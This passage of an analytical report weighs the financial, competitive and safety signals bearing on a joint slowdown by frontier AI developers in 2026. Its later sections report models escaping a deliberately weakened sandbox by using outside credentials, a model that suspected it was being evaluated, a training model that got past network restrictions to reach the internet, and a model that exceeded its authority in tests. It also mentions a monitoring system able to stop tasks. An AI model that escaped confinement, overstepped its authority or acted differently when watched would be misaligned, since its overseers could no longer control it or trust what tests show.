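| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Space business, investors and rent from Anthropic | $75 billion share offering in June; up to $120.5 billion due from Anthropic by 2029 |

The two kinds of company differ less than they did. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google plans to raise $80 billion. This means that even one of the world's most profitable companies wants outsiders to share the cost of its AI data centers. But if investors lost interest in AI, Google and Meta could carry on more slowly using their other income, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have to cut back much sooner.

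A company with other income can also pause alone at less risk, so it has less need of a joint agreement. This may help to explain why Zuckerberg could hold back a Meta model for months without asking anyone else to wait. SpaceX is in a more unusual position because it owns xAI and also rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor, for billions of dollars a month. If a slowdown led Anthropic to rent fewer chips, SpaceX would lose revenue even if xAI's models gained from the slowdown.

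### Plenty of money and too little of it

Anthropic had $131.7 billion on hand in June and has since raised up to $93.5 billion from the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) also reports a $26 billion private placement with technology and chip companies. The total, about $250 billion, would cover some 60 percent of the computing contracts in the lower count, which run for up to ten years, so Anthropic can afford to wait a few months.

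Anthropic can equally afford to race, and it has moved both toward and away from a pause around the times it raised money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (itbb) points out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) notes that the company suggested in June that the world should have the option of a slowdown, just after a $65 billion funding round. It announced the delay to its next model on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. These three cases point in different directions and are too few to establish a pattern.

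Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC all took part in the private placement. They sell or make the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so they have no reason to welcome a joint pause, even if it raised Anthropic's profits.

A shortage of money could make a joint pause more attractive. Each developer spends heavily on its next model largely because its rivals do, so if investors stopped funding them, they could all save money by pausing together. There are already signs of strain. In the weeks around Anthropic's listing, chipmakers and cloud companies faced pressure over their valuations and rising costs, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic va fi inclus pe 21 decembrie în indicele Nasdaq 100*.

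But a funding squeeze can also make a developer race harder. A company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old needs new models to pay its bills, and needs them even more when it has to persuade doubtful investors. A squeeze also affects rivals unequally. If OpenAI ran short of money while Google did not, Google would do better to keep going until OpenAI dropped out than to sign an agreement that rescued it. If every developer ran short at once, they might all cut spending without any agreement, which would be a parallel slowdown. A funding squeeze is therefore strong evidence that AI development will slow, but much weaker evidence that developers will make a deal.

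### Do high fixed costs favor a joint pause?

A pause doesn't reduce spending that a developer has already committed to. From December, Anthropic's SpaceX contract alone will cost about 42 percent of its estimated monthly revenue. A company in that position needs its sales to grow or at least not fall. A joint pause helps it only if the pause protects revenue from models already on sale or lets the company avoid costs it hasn't yet committed to.

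A coordinated pause could both reduce a developer's revenue and protect it. If no rival releases a better model, customers have less reason to switch, and each developer can sell its current model for longer. Developers would also have less reason to cut prices, which would raise suspicions of price-fixing. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic reduced its Opus prices by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July. A developer that avoided another round of such cuts could gain more than the $3.7 billion a month it would lose from the delay.

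Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the main threat to this gain. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best paid models by about four months. If the leading American companies stopped improving their models and the makers of open models did not, customers could get an equally good model for much less money after about four months. If the leaders continued at half speed, this would take about eight months. Moonshot already offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer with high fixed costs therefore gains from a short pause that binds its closest rivals, but would lose from a long one that let cheaper models catch up. This is a reason to expect such companies to propose waiting periods of weeks or a few months, and to insist that any longer limit cover the makers of open models.

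### Anthropic's prospectus

In its prospectus, published on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Yeni Şafak quotes a further warning that safety work "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits.

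Mowshowitz found two further points in the filing that bear on a joint slowdown. Anthropic regards every part of pacing beyond embedded evaluators as something the whole industry must do. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use its models to build better ones. That warning seems to conflict with Amodei's proposal, five weeks later, for a legal limit on the speed of that process. The two are consistent if Anthropic, like a player in an assurance game, believes that it can't slow down alone but could under a law that binds its rivals.

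Warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence than they look. Shareholders can sue a company over a risk it failed to mention, so lawyers list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. The delay is stronger evidence because the company reported it as a fact, not a possibility.

### November 30

Amodei's six-week delay made headlines on Monday, November 30. It is unclear whether this was the delay in the prospectus or a further one. If it was the same one, investors already knew about it when they bought shares in the offering. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9 percent that day.

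Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose roughly 7 percent around the opening of the market. They had begun to rise earlier. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) had them up about 11 percent on the previous Friday and more than 3 percent before Monday's opening. About a quarter of an hour later, an Austrian finance site carried a Financial Times headline, *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026). finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) gives a late-morning price.

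| New York time | Share price | Change from Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, close | $91.88 | |
| Monday, 8:53 a.m., before the opening | | More than 3% |
| 9:30 a.m., opening | $96.71 | 5.3% |
| 11:06 a.m. | $99.07 | 7.8% |
| Close | $106.45 | 15.9% |

So about half of the gain came after 11 a.m., when traders had known of the delay for two hours. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that evening. Index funds promise to hold the same shares as an index, so they had to buy Anthropic that day whatever its managers had announced. About 377 million shares changed hands, roughly a third of the number sold in the offering.

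Index buying doesn't fully explain the rise either. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7 percent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Other news was also pushing Anthropic's price up. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) lists new buy recommendations from brokers, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions talk of strong November sales and of an announcement about encryption. Some investors may also have thought that a careful company would fare better with regulators. *Anthropic-Aktie* concludes that outsiders can't tell which of these causes mattered most.

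Even without other news that day, the share price would have revealed little about how investors viewed the delay. The estimated $5.4 billion cost of a six-week delay is about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's market value, which rose by some 35 times that amount on November 30 alone. In their first two weeks of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, fell as low as $73.85 and then recovered. A reaction to a delay of this size could not be distinguished from movements this large. At most, the day's trading shows that investors did not respond with an obvious sell-off.

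Investors who disliked a pause would also have trouble stopping one. Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will elect most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders could still sell, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money or to pay its staff in shares. With about $250 billion raised or in hand, Anthropic could ignore the higher cost of raising money for a long time.

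The next fair test of investors' reaction may come in January, when Anthropic decides whether its safety work is far enough along to begin pretraining. The reaction would be easier to measure if the announcement fell on a day without index changes and analysts compared Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies over the next few hours. Price moves in December will be too hard to interpret, because up to 303 million more shares may come onto the market on December 15 and Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on December 21.

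### OpenAI stays private

In September Altman ruled out a share offering in 2026, which he called an "ill-advised moment" to go public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that market conditions were not the reason. In *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express, 2026), Altman said that OpenAI had work to do on safety and on how companies and governments could cooperate. He also said that the leading companies might be close to announcing an agreement to slow development. They had not announced one by December 3.

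OpenAI's postponement is weak evidence that it was preparing for a pause, even though a private company has no daily share price to defend and fewer outside shareholders to satisfy. OpenAI had been considering a long wait before the summer's incidents. When it disclosed its confidential filing on June 8, it said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be public in 2027 and that the $122 billion it raised in March gave it flexibility. Altman's safety argument therefore supports a decision that OpenAI had largely made already. Waiting also lets the company see how investors treat Anthropic before it goes public itself.

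The postponement moves the difficult months before OpenAI's listing into 2027. In the months before an offering, a company wants to show fast growth and a strong new model, and a pause would hurt both. A pause that also bound Anthropic and Google would hurt less, since investors compare the companies. OpenAI will probably become less willing to slow down alone as its listing approaches, but it could become more interested in shared limits.

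### Which figures move first

Among financial signals, long contracts for computing power come earliest, because developers sign them years before they use the chips. Anthropic signed or amended its SpaceX agreements between May and October 2026, the same months in which it began calling for a way to slow down. The contracts show that it did not expect a slowdown to reduce its need for chips very much, but they don't prove that it planned to race, since it could use the chips to serve customers. If a developer began asking suppliers for the right to cancel or postpone deliveries, that would be an unusually early hint that it expected limits on training, although it might equally be short of money.

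Fundraising plans can also help predict a pause, because the best time for a company to announce a costly one is just after it has raised money and the worst is just before. Borrowing costs can give an early warning of financial strain. Lenders receive a fixed payment and gain nothing extra if the company wins the race, so they care mostly about whether it can pay its bills. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and that its junior debt yields about 8.5 percent. A jump in several developers' yields at once would be a better sign of general strain than a fall in one company's shares.

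Revenue is a late signal. A model Anthropic would have begun training in November would not have gone on sale for months, so the delay can't reduce sales until some time in 2027, and the company will report those sales only after each quarter ends. Estimates of the run rate appear sooner, but they are unaudited and don't show why sales changed. Share prices react within minutes to a decision the company has already made. They can influence the next decision only if they stay low long enough to make new capital expensive.

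## Competitive signals: leads, catch-up and releases

How much a developer loses by slowing down depends largely on what its rivals do in the meantime, so it has to judge how far ahead or behind it is and how soon that could change. An agreement should be easier to reach when few developers are close to the front, because each has fewer rivals to trust. It should also be easier when developers outside the agreement need a long time to catch up, and when released models are a good guide to what each company has built. The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because a near tie and a clear lead each remove a different obstacle.

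### How wide the gaps are

Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind them. These are judgments by a well-informed competitor, not measurements. He has a stake in the estimate for China because, under his rule, democracies can slow down for longer if their lead over China is longer. ChinaTalk's estimate of 6 to 7 months is at the short end of his range.

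Epoch AI's figure of about four months for open models is closer to a measurement. Researchers estimate such a lag by counting the months between when a paid model first reached a given score on a set of tests and when an open model matched it. The method captures only what the tests measure, and developers can train their models to do well on familiar tests. This may be why the lag for open models looks shorter than the Chinese lag, even though Chinese companies make some of the best open models.

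| Gap | Size | Source of the figure | Six weeks as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between leading American companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei's judgment | Nearly half, if the gap is three months |
| Open models behind the best paid ones | About four months | Epoch AI, from test scores | About a third |
| Chinese developers behind American ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei's judgment | 12 to 23 percent |

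Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore large compared with its lead over American rivals but small compared with the American lead over China. Under Amodei's rule, American companies could take about four such delays in a row if they lead China by six months, and eight if they lead by a year. If the lead is closer to the four-month lag of open models, they could take fewer than three. These counts are slightly low, because Anthropic expects to recover part of the lost time.

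### How often the leader changes

The company Artificial Analysis combines each model's results on many tests into one index, which gives a rough record of who is ahead. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026) showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on September 7. By September 29, the company's page on Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, showed it in first place with 58.

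Google took the lead on October 28, when Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on a revised version of the index, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026). Three weeks later, Google announced Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 and ranked third, according to its *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Google did not name the two models ahead of Neon, but both must have outscored Carbon, unless Artificial Analysis had since raised Carbon's score.

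First place has probably changed hands three times in ten weeks. The margins were small, and the scores of 58 and 59 are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the index. Other tests also rank the models differently. Neon came first on the same company's index of coding agents and second on the Vals Index, another combined score.

Judging by this record, a leading developer that delayed for six weeks would probably lose first place, since the lead might change once or twice in that time. But losing first place for a few weeks has not yet put any developer out of the race. Meta held back a Muse model for several months and still caught up with the leaders in October. A short pause may therefore reduce a developer's chance of eventually winning by less than its executives fear, provided the lost weeks do not compound.

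The number of developers near the front is less encouraging. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each held or shared first place since September, and Meta's arrival adds a fourth company whose refusal could spoil an agreement. The products also compete closely on price. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on November 9, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20 percent below its predecessor's, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A developer that paused could easily lose customers who can switch at no extra cost.

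### What released models leave out

All the test scores above come from released models, and companies often have better ones they haven't released. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February 2026 until June 9, when it launched a public version called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered the model too disruptive for more than a handful of organizations to use. The hold lasted about four months, the same as Epoch's estimate of the open models' lag, so an open model four months behind Anthropic's public models could have been as much as eight months behind its best internal one.

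More evidence of unreleased models appeared in the autumn. On November 17, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Five days later, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record that included an unreleased model already ahead of GPT-6.2. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal use of a frontier model and suspended public launches of new ones. This suggests that Anthropic also has a stronger model than those it sells.

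Measuring the gap between internal and released models in months can understate how much it has grown. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so a four-month delay before release now represents about as much progress as an eight-month delay did before. Hidden leads of that size make it harder to agree on the terms of a slowdown or pause. Suspending only releases can make the problem worse, because a company that keeps improving its models without releasing them will look slower than it is.

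Followers also learn from the models that leaders release, including through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic complains that others do this illicitly with Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and OpenAI strengthened its own protections when it launched GPT-6.2. If leaders released fewer models, followers who rely on distillation would have less to copy and might catch up more slowly. Estimates based on lags measured during a race may therefore overstate how quickly leaders would lose their lead in a pause.

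### Launches after the September endorsements

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call for pacing on September 12. Over the next ten weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched new models nine times between them, and Meta, which had rejected a joint slowdown, did so once.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By September 29 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
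| End of September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model below GPT-6 Astra |
| October 1 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| October 13 | Meta | New Muse models |
| October 28 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected security specialists; wider access from November 10 |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations |
| By mid-November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for everyday use |
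| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| November 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) gives the date for Opus 5.5, and ASCII.jp reported the Sonnet launch the same month. OpenAI dated the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Google DeepMind announced Carbon in a post on October 28. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the date of Carbon's wider release, and The Indian Express' *Google debuts Gemini 4 Neon, an AI model aimed at complex tasks* gives the date for Neon. Argon's date is less certain. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* puts it at October 1, while Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) puts it two weeks before Carbon, perhaps counting from a wider release.

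Google launched the most models, with four Gemini 4 releases in about seven weeks. Neon replaced Argon, which was less than two months old. Hassabis had not promised to slow anything, so Google broke no commitment.

Anthropic's launches came closer together after the endorsement than before it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Fable 5.1 followed 84 days later, on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that.

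OpenAI's record on slowing its releases is mixed. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested in September that GPT-6 Astra might be the company's last major release for a while, because OpenAI had slowed its frontier work after the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, OpenAI abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model often ignored instructions. But within days it launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, as part of what Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* describes as an escalating price war with Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. OpenAI took about eleven weeks to replace GPT-6 Astra as its flagship, compared with just under two months between GPT-6 Astra and the family before it, so abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the next flagship by a few weeks.

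### What the launches say about a future agreement

The companies have a reasonable defense for continuing to launch. Pacing never meant a halt, and the other leaders endorsed a joint effort whose terms nobody had yet agreed on. If one company had stopped launching on its own, it would have lost customers without slowing its rivals.

Many of the models were also probably well into development by September. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Companies now move faster, but they still need time to refine and test a model after its main training. A company that cancels a nearly finished model saves little of the model's cost and gives up most of the revenue it would have earned.

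Some launches may have reduced risk, because the new models behaved better than the ones they replaced. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Three outside organizations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But it expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated, so its behavior in the tests is a less reliable guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

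This defense is weaker for launches that sped up the race for AI research itself. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework, meaning that it can contribute substantially to improving AI systems. Before the release, OpenAI built a monitoring system called Control Room that can stop the model's tasks inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the threshold but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most. Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That makes it harder to blame the lack of an agreement for all of the company's later decisions.

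A forecaster should not lower the probability of an agreement much because of a launch. Launches are routine, so their absence is more informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that in any ten weeks before an agreement exists, a company willing to sign has a 90 percent chance of launching something and an unwilling company has a 95 percent chance. A forecaster who gave a 20 percent chance that the company was willing should lower it only to about 19 percent if the company launched something in those ten weeks, but raise it to about 33 percent if it did not.

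Anthropic's suspension of launches, announced on November 30, can be tested this way. It came three weeks after Fable 5.2, when customers already had a new model and Anthropic had little to lose by waiting. Based on the company's two most recent gaps between releases, the next Fable would appear between January 17 and February 1, 2027. A launch before then would mean the suspension had not visibly slowed the company. If February passed without one, Anthropic would have begun to give up something customers could notice.

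### When AI speeds up AI research

One of Amodei's two reasons for pacing was AI's growing role in building its successors, and Anthropic's demonstrations suggest why. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. The task required the same kind of long, coordinated technical work as AI research.

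When AI speeds up AI research, developers become more afraid of falling behind for good. If AI doubles the speed of one developer's research and does nothing for a rival's, a three-month lead, measured in progress at the old speed, grows to six months after three months and to nine after six. The rival can no longer count on catching up with its next model, as companies have done so far. If no developer knows whether it will be the one to pull ahead, they may all prefer a limit on AI-assisted research to an even chance of losing permanently.

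The acceleration also increases the reward for cheating on such a limit. Suppose an agreement barred developers from using their newest models in research, and one of them did so secretly. At the speeds in METR's range for Anthropic, the cheat would gain the following lead over a developer that kept its promise and progressed at the old speed:

| Speed with AI's help | Lead after 3 months | Lead after 6 months |
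|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 12 months |

Three months of undetected cheating at double speed would gain as much as the usual gap between leading American developers. Six months at triple speed would gain as much as the top of Amodei's range for the lead over China. The gains could be larger, because a better model would speed up later research.

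Developers may become afraid as soon as they notice the acceleration, while the reward for cheating keeps growing as AI speeds up development further. An agreement may be easiest to reach while AI's help is large enough to alarm everyone but small enough that evaluators could catch a cheating developer before it gained a decisive lead. Agreement is also easier if no company is known to benefit much more than the others, because a company that expected to pull ahead would have little reason to sign. METR's published estimate covers only Anthropic, so Anthropic's rivals cannot yet tell from outside how they compare.

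Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small test of how much a company will sacrifice alone. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen it. A forecaster would learn more from Anthropic moving toward 60 days, or from OpenAI or Google adopting a similar wait, than from another month of launches.

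### A near tie or a clear leader

The argument that a near tie favors a joint slowdown is that equal limits are fair only between developers at the same level, since each gives up about the same amount and neither has to surrender a lead. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, pacing begins only once the follower has caught up. The timing of the September endorsements fits this view, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were level on Artificial Analysis's index five days before Amodei published his essay. However, the July attack on Hugging Face is a more obvious explanation for the timing. Meta also had not endorsed a joint slowdown by December 3, seven weeks after it drew level.

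Others expect more from a clear leader, because it risks less by waiting. Anthropic delayed Mythos when it believed it was months ahead, and it no longer promises in its policy to pause in a close race. Amodei argues that a leading company also has more influence in moving rivals toward safer practices, partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", since rivals work harder to catch up.

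Both arguments are sound, but they predict different outcomes. A clear lead makes a unilateral pause more likely, because the leader needs nobody's consent, but it makes an agreement more likely only if rivals accept terms that keep them behind. A near tie makes equal terms easier to accept, but any developer that cheats immediately takes the lead. A developer that secretly works at twice its rivals' speed is three months ahead after three months if it started level with them. If it started six months behind, it needs six months to draw level, which gives evaluators longer to detect the cheating.

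The American companies are close enough in capability to accept equal limits, so a deal among them depends mainly on how quickly they can detect a breach. A lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers would give American companies time to respond to Chinese cheating, but Chinese developers have little reason to accept a limit that preserves that lead.

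## Danger signals: incidents, test results and pressure from staff

Money and competition determine how much a developer would lose by slowing down, and fear of what its models might do is the main reason to accept that loss. OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety before the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). By December 3, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed a total of twelve pauses and delays for safety or security.

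This record can be used to test whether a frightening incident brings rivals together. In 2026, incidents often stopped work at the company concerned, but no rival is known to have paused because of them, and the agreements that followed did not limit anyone's pace of development.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table leaves out the weeks that two Anthropic models spent offline under American export controls, because Anthropic did not choose that stop.

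| Who and when | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long | How the public learned | Did a rival follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Mythos's skill at finding security flaws | General release of Mythos | Use by a few organizations | About four months | Company announcement, April 7 | Not at the time; OpenAI later gave Astra to selected partners first |
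| OpenAI, mid-2026 | New kinds of failure in a long-running model | Staff access to the model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Company post | No |
| OpenAI, July | The attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Other research | Runs resumed one by one over several weeks | Company post, August 18 | No |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | A test result for Astra | Astra work below a new security standard | Astra work that met it | Much of it still on hold on August 18 | Statement to Axios the same day | No |
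| OpenAI, August | The July attack and the Astra result | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, tests, products | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 | Company post, August 18 | No |
| Anthropic, summer | Incidents during security tests | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Products, other training | Several weeks | Company post, August 31 | No |
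| Meta, by September | Safety and security work | Launch of a Muse model | Not disclosed | Several months | Zuckerberg's post in mid-September | No |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | ChatGPT and the public service for software developers | 11 days | Company report, September 25 | No |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | Its October release | Launch of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on November 17 | Press report, September 28 | No |
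| Anthropic, November to January | None; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller internal research | At least six weeks | Prospectus, October 26 (probably the same delay); essay, November 30 | Not by December 3 |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Risk of recursive self-improvement | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety and security research | 14 days per model, as a trial | Essay, November 30 | Not by December 3 |
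| Anthropic, late 2026 | Safeguards against misuse not ready | General release of some newer models | Sale of existing models | Until the safeguards improve | Essay, November 30 | Not by December 3 |

Google and xAI are missing from this list because neither has announced a pause, though they may have paused without saying so. PYMNTS published *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* in August, a month before Meta's own delay became public. Companies tend to disclose pauses late, so a list like this will probably miss the most recent ones.

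### What made the companies stop

Four of the twelve cases followed an incident, and another four came after a test or after staff noticed what a model did or could do. In the remaining four, the company simply decided its safeguards should be better. The sorting is rough, because OpenAI's two-week halt in August had more than one cause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both the July attack and the evidence about Astra, a then-unreleased model. Axios reported in July that Altman had told reporters the attack forced the company to pause training. By August 18 the company was telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Companies have reasons to present a pause as foresight, so forecasters can expect them to play down the incident in later accounts.

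The Astra result is the clearest case of a developer pausing work because of a test. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. That day the company said it was pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the July attack.

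A written rule explains the speed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The rule doesn't order a pause, but development has to wait if the safeguards aren't ready. Such a stop is easier to forecast than one that follows an accident, because outsiders can read the rule in advance and watch test scores approach the threshold. But the rule binds OpenAI only loosely, because its leaders can reject the advice of the internal safety group that oversees the framework, and in August the company was already rewriting the document.

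Incidents do not always lead to a pause. Every major AI company had reported recent cyber incidents by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), yet only OpenAI and Anthropic have said they stopped any training as a result.

The pauses that followed incidents lasted about as long as the repairs. In September a model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI's conditions for resuming were proof that the gap was closed and further attempts to break the system. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted after 11 days, according to The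 Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It abandoned the run in which the incident occurred.

A company that pauses until it has fixed a particular fault gives little evidence of whether it would accept a slower pace afterwards. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, or 3 percent of a year, and some research continued during it. Even so, when OpenAI called for shared standards on November 30, it said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost."

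The new safeguards also permanently increase the computing power a company needs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. A company that does this is at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals don't. It therefore has a commercial reason to want a common standard even after its fear has faded, and this may be a more lasting link between an incident and an agreement than fear is.

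### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is the best evidence that a company can stop without an accident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's statement that the delay did not follow a safety or security incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred. Amodei said the reason was a higher standard for alignment and for protecting the model's weights.

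Amodei denied only that incidents prompted this particular decision. The summer's events still seem likely to have changed what Anthropic considers good enough. After its own incidents, the company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, and its incident review came only a few months before the delay.

Some readers of the post suspected Anthropic gave up little by delaying. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. No outsider can rule this out, but Anthropic has made other changes that would be odd during a routine gap in training. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work over several months, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. It is moving more than 100 others. It also now requires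 staff to train and run its most sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access.

Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again if its safety work is not far enough along in January. A second postponement would be stronger evidence than the first, because the company would be giving up a date it had already announced.

### Whether rivals followed

Under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, a dangerous test result at one company makes the others pause related work too. The Astra result is the closest real case, and OpenAI made it public on the same day. A week later, on August 14, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a report.

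Anthropic had probably stopped some work by then. On August 31 it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). If the pause lasted at least three weeks and had ended by August 31, it began by August 10, eight days before OpenAI announced its own. In that case, Anthropic was responding to its own incidents, and the two companies were slowing at the same time without coordinating. Anthropic's statements of August 14 and August 31 can both be true, since it paused only some of its training, but anyone who relied on the first would have guessed wrong about what the company was doing.

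OpenAI's September pause had no visible effect on rivals. Anthropic and Google kept launching models that were probably already nearly finished, and neither announced any change to its training. OpenAI's customers noticed little because the pause did not affect ChatGPT, as Beijing Business Today reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's pause would have had trouble doing so. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce it until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that had slowed in response could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. Rivals that want to respond to one another's pauses need prompt notice of when a pause ends as well as when it begins.

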